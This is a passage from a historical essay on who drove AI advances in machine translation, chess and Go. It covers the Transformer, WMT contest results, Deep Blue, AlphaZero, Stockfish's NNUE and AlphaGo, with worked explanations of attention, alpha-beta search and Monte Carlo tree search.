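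Sutskever's networks beat an ordinary phrase-based system but not the best one. Their scores were helped by a trick that a linguist would be unlikely to suggest, feeding in the source sentence backwards. This put the first words of the source next to the first words of the translation and raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Bahdanau's low score comes mostly from a vocabulary of only 30,000 words. On sentences without unknown words, his network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6. In 2015, a Google team that included Sutskever passed the contest record with 37.5.

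Translation specialists caught up almost at once. The University of Edinburgh was a centre of phrase-based research, but in 2016 its group entered neural systems in eight contests and, among systems that used only the permitted data, came first or tied for first in seven. Its members, led by Rico Sennrich, had solved much of the vocabulary problem by splitting rare words into pieces.

Google began to replace its phrase-based service in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. Mike Schuster, one of the project's leaders, had come from speech recognition, and the company's translation team worked with its neural-network researchers. People fluent in both languages rated 500 sentences per language pair from 0 to 6:

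| Languages | Phrase-based | Neural | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English→French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| English→Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Spanish→English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 |
| French→English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| Chinese→English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

The neural system closed between 59% and 88% of the gap to human translators. These figures somewhat overstate its quality, because the raters saw isolated sentences and could not notice, for instance, a name that changed from one sentence to the next. Google also found that tuning its English–French system for BLEU raised the score from 40.4 to 41.2, while human ratings fell from 4.46 to 4.44.

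### Attention and the Transformer

Translation also gave AI its most widely used general method, *attention*. In Sutskever's system, the first network compressed every sentence, however long, into 8,000 numbers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio let the second network use the individual source words instead. Before writing each word, it gives the source words weights that add up to 1. To write "heavy", it might put 0.9 on *forte* and 0.1 on *pluie*. It then multiplies the list of numbers representing each source word by that word's weight and adds up the results. Attention descends from IBM's alignments, and the paper's title calls the method "jointly learning to align and translate".

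Bahdanau's network still read a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow. In 2017 eight researchers at Google removed that step. In their design, the Transformer, every word attends to every other word at once:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

The network learns to compute three lists of numbers for each word: a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). It multiplies a word's query by every key to get a score for each word, then divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, to keep them in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. The Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English–German translation, more than two points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

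A method developed for translation now works in nearly every domain and led to later advances there, but only some of the people who developed it were translation specialists. Of the eight people behind the Transformer, Ashish Vaswani had written his doctoral thesis on statistical translation and Jakob Uszkoreit had worked on Google Translate. Most of the other six had not specialised in translation, and neither had Bahdanau. Alex Graves had used a similar mechanism in 2013 to generate handwriting, so attention might well have appeared without translation.

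Translation mainly contributed a good place to test ideas. It had millions of free training examples, an annual public contest, and long sentences that exposed the weakness of earlier networks. People with other interests then applied the Transformer elsewhere. Of the four people who wrote OpenAI's first GPT paper, in 2018, only Sutskever had worked on translation, and for him it was one use of neural networks among several. A forecaster who followed translation in 2017 would have learned about the Transformer early, which would have been very useful, but would have had little idea who would make the next advance with it.

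### Chat models enter the contest

Outsiders returned to translation with general chat models. Researchers have compared translation systems every year since 2006 at WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet", where an LLM is a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot. In that year's comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished first or tied for first in nine of the eleven language pairs.

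The 2025 contest was harder because the organisers deliberately chose difficult texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human scores for 16 language pairs. Annotators marked each error and then gave a score from 0 to 100, except for Japanese→Chinese and English→Korean, where they only marked errors. The scores for those two pairs are penalties, so zero is perfect.

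| Languages | Human translator | Best chat model | Best dedicated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→Chinese | 82.1 | Claude 4, 86.9 | Algharb, 88.4 |
| English→Ukrainian | 87.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.3 | Algharb, 90.0 |
| English→Italian | none | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.4 | GemTrans, 79.4 |
| English→Japanese | 89.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | Algharb, 85.7 |
| English→Korean | −1.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −2.7 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, −2.5 |
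| Czech→Ukrainian | 90.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92.9 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 91.8 |
| Czech→German | 82.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.7 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 87.2 |
| English→Czech | 84.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 87.1 |
| English→Serbian | 88.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.2 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 92.2 |
| English→Russian | 70.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 80.2 |
| English→Bhojpuri | 92.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.9 | Algharb, 91.1 |
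| Japanese→Chinese | −3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −4.4 | Algharb, −5.8 |
| English→Estonian | 83.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | Wenyiil, 72.6 |
| English→Icelandic | 87.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | Erlendur, 68.3 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | IRB-MT, 51.9 |
| English→Maasai | 9.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.8 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 4.8 |

Dedicated systems won outright only in English→Chinese. In the next four rows the difference from the best chat model was not statistically significant, and in the other eleven the chat model won. Dedicated systems did worst in some of the languages with less training text. Several scored below 4 in Egyptian Arabic, where the organisers noticed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead.

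"Dedicated" systems were also much less specialized than in Systran's day. All but one of the outside teams used language models. Algharb was built from Qwen 3, a general model from Alibaba, and Erlendur, the Icelandic specialist, ran on Claude. Systran itself entered English→Japanese with an adapted version of EuroLLM, an open European language model, and finished between thirteenth and sixteenth.

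Automatic scores were again unreliable. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best scores in all but one language pair, yet human judges ranked it much lower. Tencent had probably trained it to do well on two of the scoring programs, as Kocmi and colleagues suggest.

### Specialists recover some ground in 2026

In 2026 the contest covered 23 language pairs. WMT (2026) added instructions to the texts, such as to use a glossary or a formal tone, and counted ignoring them as an error. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the human scores for 16 of the pairs, so its ranking is not the official one. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first. By a rough average of the gaps the paper reports, four of the six strongest contest systems (Gemini 3.1 Pro, TRIVE, Wayfinder and Lumen) were within about half a point of one another, and the other two, GPT-5.5 and the University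 of Amsterdam's UvA-MT, were about two points behind.

Lumen, a specialist translation model, has only 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which makes its near-tie with Gemini impressive. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba built it from Qwen 3. Alibaba first trained the model further on multilingual text and translated sentences. The model then produced eight translations of each passage, another AI model graded them, and training made the better ones more likely. Finally, Alibaba used a larger Qwen model to teach it to follow instructions. In Alibaba's own test, Lumen scored 4.60 out of 5, against 4.63 for GPT-5.5 and 4.59 for Gemini. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged that test, had also graded Lumen's translations during training, so the human scores are better evidence.

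Amsterdam's group, by contrast, entered a system that contains no translation model of its own, even though one member, Christof Monz, co-wrote the contest's first report, in 2006. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate a text and then make seven attempts to improve the translation. Gemini compares the candidates in pairs, and the system selects the one with the best record. The group contributed a procedure for sampling and voting that would suit many other tasks.

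Specialists now compete mainly by using less computation. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), published in November, presents a translation model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. On most of the 2026 contest's language pairs, it scored 85.6 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 89.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, which were allowed to reason before answering. It beat some general models that needed over 30 times as much computation. Two AI judges gave these scores, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also competed and came first. A different automatic judge scored Tencent's model within a point of GPT and Claude and ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

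### The four questions

| Question | Candide, from the late 1980s | Neural translation, 2013–2016 | Chat models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the lead people insiders? | No. They came from speech recognition, mathematics and physics. | Blunsom was. Sutskever, Cho and Bahdanau were not. | Mostly not. They were building general language models. |
| Was the organisation an insider? | Partly. IBM had worked on rule-based translation. | Google was. Montreal's laboratory was not. | Google was. OpenAI and Anthropic were not. |
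| Was the method general? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much domain knowledge did people build in? | Little at first, then some grammar | Very little beyond the translated examples | Almost none |

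## Chess: Deep Blue, AlphaZero and the return of the specialists

Chess is the first example in Sutton's essay. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, and Sutton presents this as a victory for massive search over attempts to program human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue's chief designer and his main partner also put an enormous amount of chess knowledge into the machine. The chief designer looks like an outsider, since he was a chip engineer who hardly played chess, but his partner had been writing chess programs since 1978.

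### Two machines at Carnegie Mellon

In the 1980s Carnegie Mellon University had two rival chess machines. Hans Berliner led development of the first, HiTech. The university's *Hans Berliner Was a Pioneer in Computer Chess* (2017) recounts that he won the world championship in correspondence chess, where players mail their moves, and took up computer chess at 40. HiTech used 64 custom chips, one for each square, and examined 175,000 positions a second. Berliner's student Carl Ebeling designed the chips, and Berliner supplied the chess knowledge.

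HiTech won the Pennsylvania state championship in July 1988. In Berliner's *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), he estimated its new rating at 2405. Chess players use Elo ratings, which turn a difference of D points into an expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should therefore score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

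Feng-hsiung Hsu, who started the second machine, had come from Taiwan to study chip design. He later gave a talk called *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, and admitted in a footnote that he had known "close to nothing". Hsu was interested in speed. At Bell Labs, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built Belle, the first machine to play at the level of an American master. Tests of Belle at different depths suggested that each extra turn of search added about 200 rating points. As Hsu remembers it in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Belle was some 800 points below the world champion, so it needed four more turns. Each turn took about six times as much computing, so the machine would have to be 6⁴, or roughly 1,300, times as fast. Hsu and his friends found this intriguing but did not believe speed alone would beat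 the champion.

In 1985 Berliner asked Hsu to help design new circuits for HiTech. Hsu thought the 64-chip design was a mistake. He reread the paper on Belle and realised he could fit its move generator, the circuit that lists the legal moves, onto one chip. Belle used a large memory to track the moves it had already tried, whereas Hsu's chip would work this out afresh each time. He wrote to Berliner, who felt Hsu had been wasting his time, and they fell out. Hsu then gave up a planned thesis on printer chips for Chinese characters and built the chip himself. In theory it could search two million positions a second, compared with Belle's 160,000.

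This was an outsider's contribution, since it took a chip designer to see that recomputing would take less room on the chip than storing. It may not have mattered much in the long run. Case (2003) explains in *Grand Challenge in Chip Design*, a review of Hsu's memoir, that five years later ordinary chips would have had room for Belle's original design, and somebody else would almost surely have built it first.

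Fellow students soon joined Hsu to build a complete machine, ChipTest. One of them, Murray Campbell, was an insider in computer chess. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), he had won the Alberta chess championship, worked on the well-known chess program AWIT and written a master's thesis on searching game trees with many processors at once. He had chosen Carnegie Mellon because of Berliner, who supervised his doctorate on chess endgames. Campbell also worked on HiTech, and he believes he was the only person on both teams.

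ChipTest won the main computer tournament in 1987. Its successor, Deep Thought, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen the next year and performed at a rating above 2650 over 25 games. HiTech also beat a grandmaster that year, Arnold Denker, but Campbell calls him "well past his prime". Berliner's team had more chess knowledge and a head start, yet the students' machine overtook theirs. HiTech's design was harder to spread over many processors, and its chips were slower.

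IBM hired the Deep Thought team in 1989. It heard about them from Peter Brown, one of the speech researchers behind Candide, who had been a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Hsu, Campbell and Joe Hoane, who was already at IBM, did most of the work on Deep Blue. Hsu was an outsider when he designed his first chip, but by the time Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 he had spent 12 years on computer chess and could hardly be called one.

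### How alpha-beta search works

Deep Blue chose its moves with the kind of search described earlier. The part that scores the positions is the *evaluation function*. It adds up features of the position, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

One feature might be the number of extra pawns the computer has, with a weight of 1. Another might be a rook on a column without pawns, with a weight of 0.3. A positive total means the position favours the computer.

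*Alpha-beta search* is a way to skip branches without any risk of changing the final choice. Suppose the computer is choosing between moves A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each:

| Computer's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −3 | Not examined | −3 or worse |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the computer, so A is worth +1. The first reply to B scores −3. B cannot be worth more than that, whatever the second reply scores, because the opponent can always choose the first. The program can therefore reject B without examining the second reply.

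The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to examine all four replies. With b moves at each turn and the best move always first, a search d turns deep (where d is even) needs to score only

2 × b^(d/2) − 1

positions instead of b^d. For 30 moves and eight turns, that is about 1.6 million instead of 656 billion. At Deep Blue's speed, this cuts the time from almost an hour to less than a hundredth of a second. If the program always tries the worst move first, it saves nothing.

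A program that stops searching at a fixed depth also makes silly mistakes, because it may stop just after its queen takes a pawn, without checking whether the opponent can take the queen. Chess programs deal with this by following captures until the position is quiet. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early test in which a program that followed captures played as well as one that didn't but searched four turns deeper. Alpha-beta works for any two-player game of this kind, but following captures draws on knowledge of chess.

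### How much chess Deep Blue knew

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. The score was level after four games, but by then he had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that the machine had serious gaps in its chess knowledge, so he prioritized knowledge over speed in the new chip. The team could have made the system two to four times as fast with more programming, but decided to put that effort into chess knowledge.

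*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the evaluation function had about 6,400 features in 1996 and over 8,000 in 1997. Hsu has elsewhere spoken of about 3,000 terms, so the total depends on what one counts. The features included pinned pieces, trapped pieces, the shelter around the king and how easily the king could still castle. The team took many of them from chess books and spent most of the time between the 1996 and 1997 matches working on evaluation.

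They also hired the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who played against the machine daily and took back moves until he found one that exposed a weakness. Benjamin explained that lining up pieces behind a pawn and keeping the option of opening that file (column) later can be better than following the advice in beginners' books to put a rook on a file with no pawns in the way. The team gave the machine a bonus for lining up pieces like this. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a closed file, and Kasparov had to defend for the rest of the game. He resigned in a position he could have drawn.

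Nielsen uses Deep Blue to argue against Sutton. He agrees that it was a triumph of massive search but thinks it was equally a triumph of expert knowledge. The record partly supports both Sutton and Nielsen.

Sutton's reading fits the 1980s best. ChipTest had a very simple evaluation function but still became the strongest chess computer of its day. Deep Thought used fast search to overtake HiTech, the work of a world-class correspondence player.

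Nielsen has the better case for the final step from Deep Thought to a win over Kasparov. While Hsu was testing his new chip, a hardware fault slowed it to about the speed of the best commercial chess program on a personal computer. It still won all ten games it played against two leading commercial programs. Hsu found that the commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses, which his machines repeatedly exploited. These games come closest to testing the effect of knowledge with speed held equal, though the programs also differed in which lines they searched more deeply.

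The two matches against Kasparov are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Deep Blue's 4–2 loss in 1996 corresponds to playing about 120 rating points below him, and its 3½–2½ win in 1997 to playing about 60 above, an improvement of 180. Campbell says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the team roughly doubled the machine's speed between the matches. If Deep Blue gained as much from speed as Belle, which gained 200 points from a sixfold increase, the doubling was worth only about 80 points. However, six games are far too few for an accurate rating, and Kasparov played the last game of the 1997 match badly.

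Deep Blue's chess knowledge mattered less as computers became faster. By 2005, Hsu thought ordinary PC programs were giving the best players trouble without all of that knowledge, just by searching deeply enough, as Sutton's argument predicts. But a team that had followed Sutton's advice in 1996 and worked only on speed would quite possibly have lost the rematch.

### Why a famous victory need not be a jump

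Chess ratings are one of the two AI trends in which AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of normal progress. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) covers the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years. Even that figure overstates the progress, because the Swedish association that compiles the ratings had introduced faster computers at about the same time as a strong new program, Rybka 3.

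This result does not settle whether Deep Blue was a jump, because the Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware and Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer with 480 special chips. Campbell calls it an outlier, several years ahead of personal computers in speed.

Berliner's figures allow a rough estimate. He calculated in 1988 that the best computers had gained about 45 points a year since 1966, and he expected a computer world champion by 1998. Deep Blue's result against Kasparov corresponds to a rating of about 2875. Measured from HiTech's 2405 nine years earlier, the jump is

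(2875 − 2405) ÷ 45 − 9 ≈ 1.4 years

If we start from Deep Thought's 2650, there is no jump. The American and international rating scales differ somewhat, and Deep Blue's rating is based on six games, but an error of 100 points would change the answer by only about two years.

The match was famous because the machine passed the best human, but one can learn little from that about how fast it was improving. A program that gains 45 points every year will pass the world champion in some year, and newspapers will report it as a sudden event. Campbell recalls that many people expected progress to level off at master strength, then at 2400, then at 2500, and raised the limit each time a machine passed it. Someone who extended the trend line, as Berliner did, would have predicted when a machine would pass the champion to within a year.

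### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a single learning method that had produced very strong programs for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It was a more general version of the company's Go program AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero used no opening library, human games or hand-written evaluation of positions.

In their place it had a neural network. The network takes in a position and puts out a probability p for each legal move and a value v, its forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first its weights are random and its forecasts are worthless. The program then plays against itself and learns in three steps:

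1. Before each move, it searches 800 possible continuations, concentrating on moves to which the network gives a high probability or which have turned out well so far.
2. It plays the game to the end and records the result z as +1, 0 or −1 for each side.
3. It adjusts the network so that p moves towards the share π of the search that each move received, and v moves towards z.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is

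(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty for large weights. Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search spends 400 of its 800 attempts on it. Training then pushes the 5% up towards 50%. If the program goes on to win a game that the network had valued at 0.1, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training also pushes the value up. A better network makes the next search better, which provides better targets for the network.

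Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces learning by self-play to Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s. Both men worked at IBM, yet the company's chess team hardly used learning. Campbell told Scientific American that machine-learning methods for games were still too primitive to help much. DeepMind had better methods and far more compute. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the practice games, and AlphaZero surpassed its chess opponent after about four hours of training.

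AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish, a free program that volunteers had been improving for years. Stockfish used alpha-beta search and a handwritten evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games, drew 72 and lost none.

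Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to the match conditions. Both programs had a fixed one minute per move, although Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into how it chooses when to spend extra time on a move. Stockfish also had too little memory for the number of processors it was using, and the version was a year old. The hardware was hard to compare because AlphaZero played on Google's own chips, which Stockfish could not use.

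DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in a second match of 1,000 games, published in *Science* in December 2018. Each side now had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had more memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The first match implies a lead of 100 Elo points and the second a lead of 52, so the critics were right that the original conditions had exaggerated AlphaZero's margin, but those conditions did not explain all of it.

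At 45 points a year, those leads equal about one or two years of progress. Ratings probably understate the difference, since strong programs draw most of their games. But AlphaZero's method was much more remarkable than its strength. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that programs written for a single game had worked well in chess and shogi, and calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

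AlphaZero's builders were closer to chess than one might expect from its general method. David Silver, the lead researcher, came from computer Go. Matthew Lai had written Giraffe, a chess program that learned its own evaluation function, before he joined DeepMind. Dharshan Kumaran is a chess grandmaster.

### The specialists respond

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so chess programmers rebuilt it. Gary Linscott, who had created the system Stockfish's volunteers use to test changes, started Leela Chess Zero in early 2018. He adapted a Go program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had also written strong chess programs. Hundreds of volunteers ran its practice games on their own graphics cards. In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known contest for chess programs.

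Stockfish's answer came from computer shogi. *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), a guide by YaneuraOu, the developer of a leading shogi program, explains that shogi programmers had been borrowing Stockfish's search for about five years and had given almost nothing back. Shogi has different pieces, so they could not borrow Stockfish's evaluation function and developed their own. In 2018 Yu Nasu introduced one based on a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network".

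AlphaZero's network is far too slow for a program that examines tens of millions of positions a second. Nasu's design avoids most of the calculation. In the chess version, each input stands for a king's square, another piece and that piece's square, such as "king on g1, white knight on f3". There are 64 × 10 × 64, or about 41,000, such inputs for each king. Nearly all of them are 0 in any position, so the first layer only adds up the weights for those that are 1.

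When a knight moves from f3 to e5, only two inputs change for each king. The program keeps a separate sum for each king, and it updates both by subtracting the weights for f3 and adding those for e5. Only a king move forces it to recompute one of the sums from the start. Three small layers then turn the result into a score. These calculations run quickly on an ordinary processor, and the alpha-beta search is unchanged.

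Hisayori Noda, the main developer of another shogi program, put NNUE into Stockfish in 2019. The reference page *Stockfish NNUE* says that he wanted to give something back to Stockfish's programmers. It also records that Motohiro Isozaki, the author of YaneuraOu, had predicted a gain of around 100 points, which seemed unbelievable at the time. When the volunteers adopted NNUE in August 2020, they measured the gain against the hand-written evaluation:

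| Time per game | Processor threads per program | Games | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 seconds a move | 1 | 60,000 | 92.8 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 seconds a move | 8 | 40,000 | 89.5 |

These figures come from Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* and have a margin of error of about two points. Isozaki, a specialist who knew both the method and the program it would go into, made a very good forecast.

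The gain was about as large as AlphaZero's lead in its first match, although the opponents were different versions of Stockfish. The first networks still depended on human knowledge. Stockfish's programmers trained them to predict the scores that the old program gave after a short search, so the networks learned indirectly from rules that experts had written. Later the programmers trained networks on positions from Leela's games, which brought AlphaZero's approach into Stockfish through another group of chess programmers. In 2024 they removed the hand-written evaluation altogether.

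By December 2022 Stockfish was winning all the main tournaments for chess programs. Outsiders had shown that a learned evaluation could beat a hand-written one, but people who had spent years on chess and shogi programs found a way to combine learned evaluation with their existing search. DeepMind had no reason to keep competing, since it had used chess to demonstrate a general method. Specialists in other domains may also regain the lead because they are still working on the problem after the newcomers have moved on.

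### The four questions

| Question | HiTech | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | Stockfish with NNUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the lead people insiders? | Berliner was. | Campbell was. Hsu was not in 1985, but he was by 1997. | Partly. Silver came from computer Go, and Lai had written a chess program. | Yes, in computer chess and shogi |
| Was the organisation an insider? | Yes | Carnegie Mellon was. IBM hired its team. | No | Yes, a volunteer chess project |
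| Was the method general? | The search was. The chips were not. | The search was. The chips were not. | Yes | Partly. It suits games similar to chess. |
| How much domain knowledge did people build in? | A great deal | A great deal: over 8,000 features | Little beyond the rules | Much less than before, though the first networks learned from hand-written evaluations |

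## Go: computer-Go veterans inside a new laboratory

AlphaGo was the second great advance in computer Go in ten years. The first came in 2006, when programmers began to combine a search tree with thousands of random games. This method is called *Monte Carlo tree search*, and AlphaGo used a version of it. Newcomers to Go did much of the work on the first advance, but AlphaGo's two lead researchers had already spent years working on Go programs.

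### Why Deep Blue's method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. A position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess.

The lack of a good evaluation function was at least as serious a problem. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead, but in Go a stone can decide a fight a hundred moves after it is played. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly et al., 2012) says that the best hand-written evaluation functions judged positions at a beginner's level. Searching deeper with alpha-beta helps little when the positions it reaches are scored that badly.

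In 1993 Bernd Brügmann, at the Max Planck Institute of Physics, wrote a Go program without an evaluation function. It finished the game many times with random moves and averaged the results. According to Coulom's *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go* (2009), nobody took the idea seriously until a few computer-Go researchers in Paris, including Bruno Bouzy, adopted it around 2000.

Rémi Coulom, then at a university in Lille, came to Go from computer chess, on which he was still publishing in 2004. He began his program, Crazy Stone, in July 2005. Game AI Forum's *Crazy Stone* records that the program won the 2006 Computer Olympiad on the small 9×9 board but scored only 2 points in 10 games on the full board.

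### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Random games, or *playouts*, give a rough idea of how good a move is. But measuring a move's winning rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 playouts. At the 5,000 playouts a second that Coulom reports, testing 250 moves this thoroughly would take over eight minutes. Monte Carlo tree search saves time by giving more playouts to the moves that look best. It repeats four steps:

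1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree until it ends.
2. Finish the game with random moves.
3. Add the result to the record of every position on the path through the tree.
4. Add the first new position to the tree.

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied the best-known rule for the first step, called UCT. They presented it at a machine-learning conference as a general method for planning. It came from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one that he has hardly tried. UCT gives each move a score:

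score = W/N + c √(ln t ÷ N)

Here N is the number of playouts that began with the move, W is how many of them it won, and t is the total number of playouts. The second term is a bonus for moves with few playouts, and c sets its size. Coulom (2007), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, uses an example with three moves and 30 playouts. With c = 1, the scores are:

| Move | Won | Winning rate | Bonus | Score |
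|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| B | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| C | 14 of 15 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 1.41 |

The next playout goes to C. B scores higher than A despite its worse record because the program has tried B less often. The program applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, so if the opponent has a good answer to C, more and more playouts will include it and C's winning rate will fall. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with enough playouts and a large enough c, the search finds the best move.

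None of this requires any knowledge of Go beyond the rules, but Coulom put the plain method's level on the full board at about 30 kyu, the rank of a beginner. (Amateur ranks count down from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan.) He then had Crazy Stone learn from human games where players tend to move, given the local pattern of stones. The program used these patterns to make playouts more realistic and to leave poor moves out of the tree, and it reached 2 kyu. MoGo, a French program by Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang and others, combined UCT with patterns that its programmers had designed by hand. It won the full-board event at the 2007 Olympiad.

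Before Monte Carlo search, the best programs ranked about 6 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server. By 2012 the program Zen ranked 4 dan, nine ranks higher. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates that Go programs had gained about one stone (a handicap worth one rank) a year for three decades, with around half of the gain coming from better hardware. Nine ranks in six years was therefore only about three years ahead of the trend. Monte Carlo search transformed how programs played Go, but their strength rose over several years as programmers added knowledge and refinements.

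### Who built AlphaGo

David Silver had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go at the University of Alberta and had worked with Gelly on the program MoGo. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) describes two extensions that made MoGo the first program to reach dan level on the small board. Aja Huang had written Erica, which won the 2010 Computer Olympiad on the full board, and had published with Coulom and with Martin Müller, Alberta's computer-Go veteran.

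DeepMind had no record in Go when Silver and Huang started the project in 2013. Hurley reports in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* that the core team grew to about 12 people. The paper that announced AlphaGo has 20 authors, and at least four of them, including Silver and Huang, had published on computer Go before the project began. Thore Graepel had written about predicting experts' moves in 2006, and Ilya Sutskever had trained neural networks to predict them in 2008. Sutskever and Nal Kalchbrenner, another of the 20, also helped develop neural translation.

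DeepMind contributed neural-network researchers, engineers and, after Google bought it in 2014, a great deal of computing power. Müller told the University of Alberta that he used to say programs were "one or two good ideas away" from challenging the top players. He thought AlphaGo had supplied those ideas, but he also credited the team's engineering, computers and size.

### Two networks and a search

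AlphaZero uses one network to produce move probabilities and predict the result. The earlier AlphaGo used a separate network for each, with a *policy network* producing the move probabilities. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on KGS. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. The researchers then had a copy play against older versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to make winning moves more likely. The improved copy beat Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, in 85% of games without searching.

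The *value network* makes the forecast, a number from −1 to +1. Silver and colleagues first trained it on the human games, but it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the network could recognise the game instead of evaluating the position. To fix this, they had the policy network play 30 million new games and took only one position from each.

The search follows the four steps above, with two changes. To choose a move within the tree, it adds to the move's average result a bonus proportional to

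P ÷ (1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The search therefore looks first at moves a strong human might play and gives the others a chance later. When it reaches the end of the tree, it averages the value network's forecast v with the result z of one fast playout:

V = ½v + ½z

If the network's forecast is 0.4 but the playout ends in a loss, V is (0.4 − 1) ÷ 2 = −0.3. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

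Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing it:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1517 |
| Crazy Stone, the best rival | 1929 |

Google's contrast between AlphaGo and a program of hand-crafted rules was fair, because AlphaGo's networks acquired most of their Go knowledge through training. But people still built some in. The input included the number of empty points next to each group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a *ladder* (a long chase in which one player threatens capture at every move) would work. Without most of these inputs, a policy network predicted human moves almost as well (54.7% instead of 55.4%), but it won only 30% of its games against the full version.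 The fast playouts also used hand-designed patterns, though fewer than other Go programs did.
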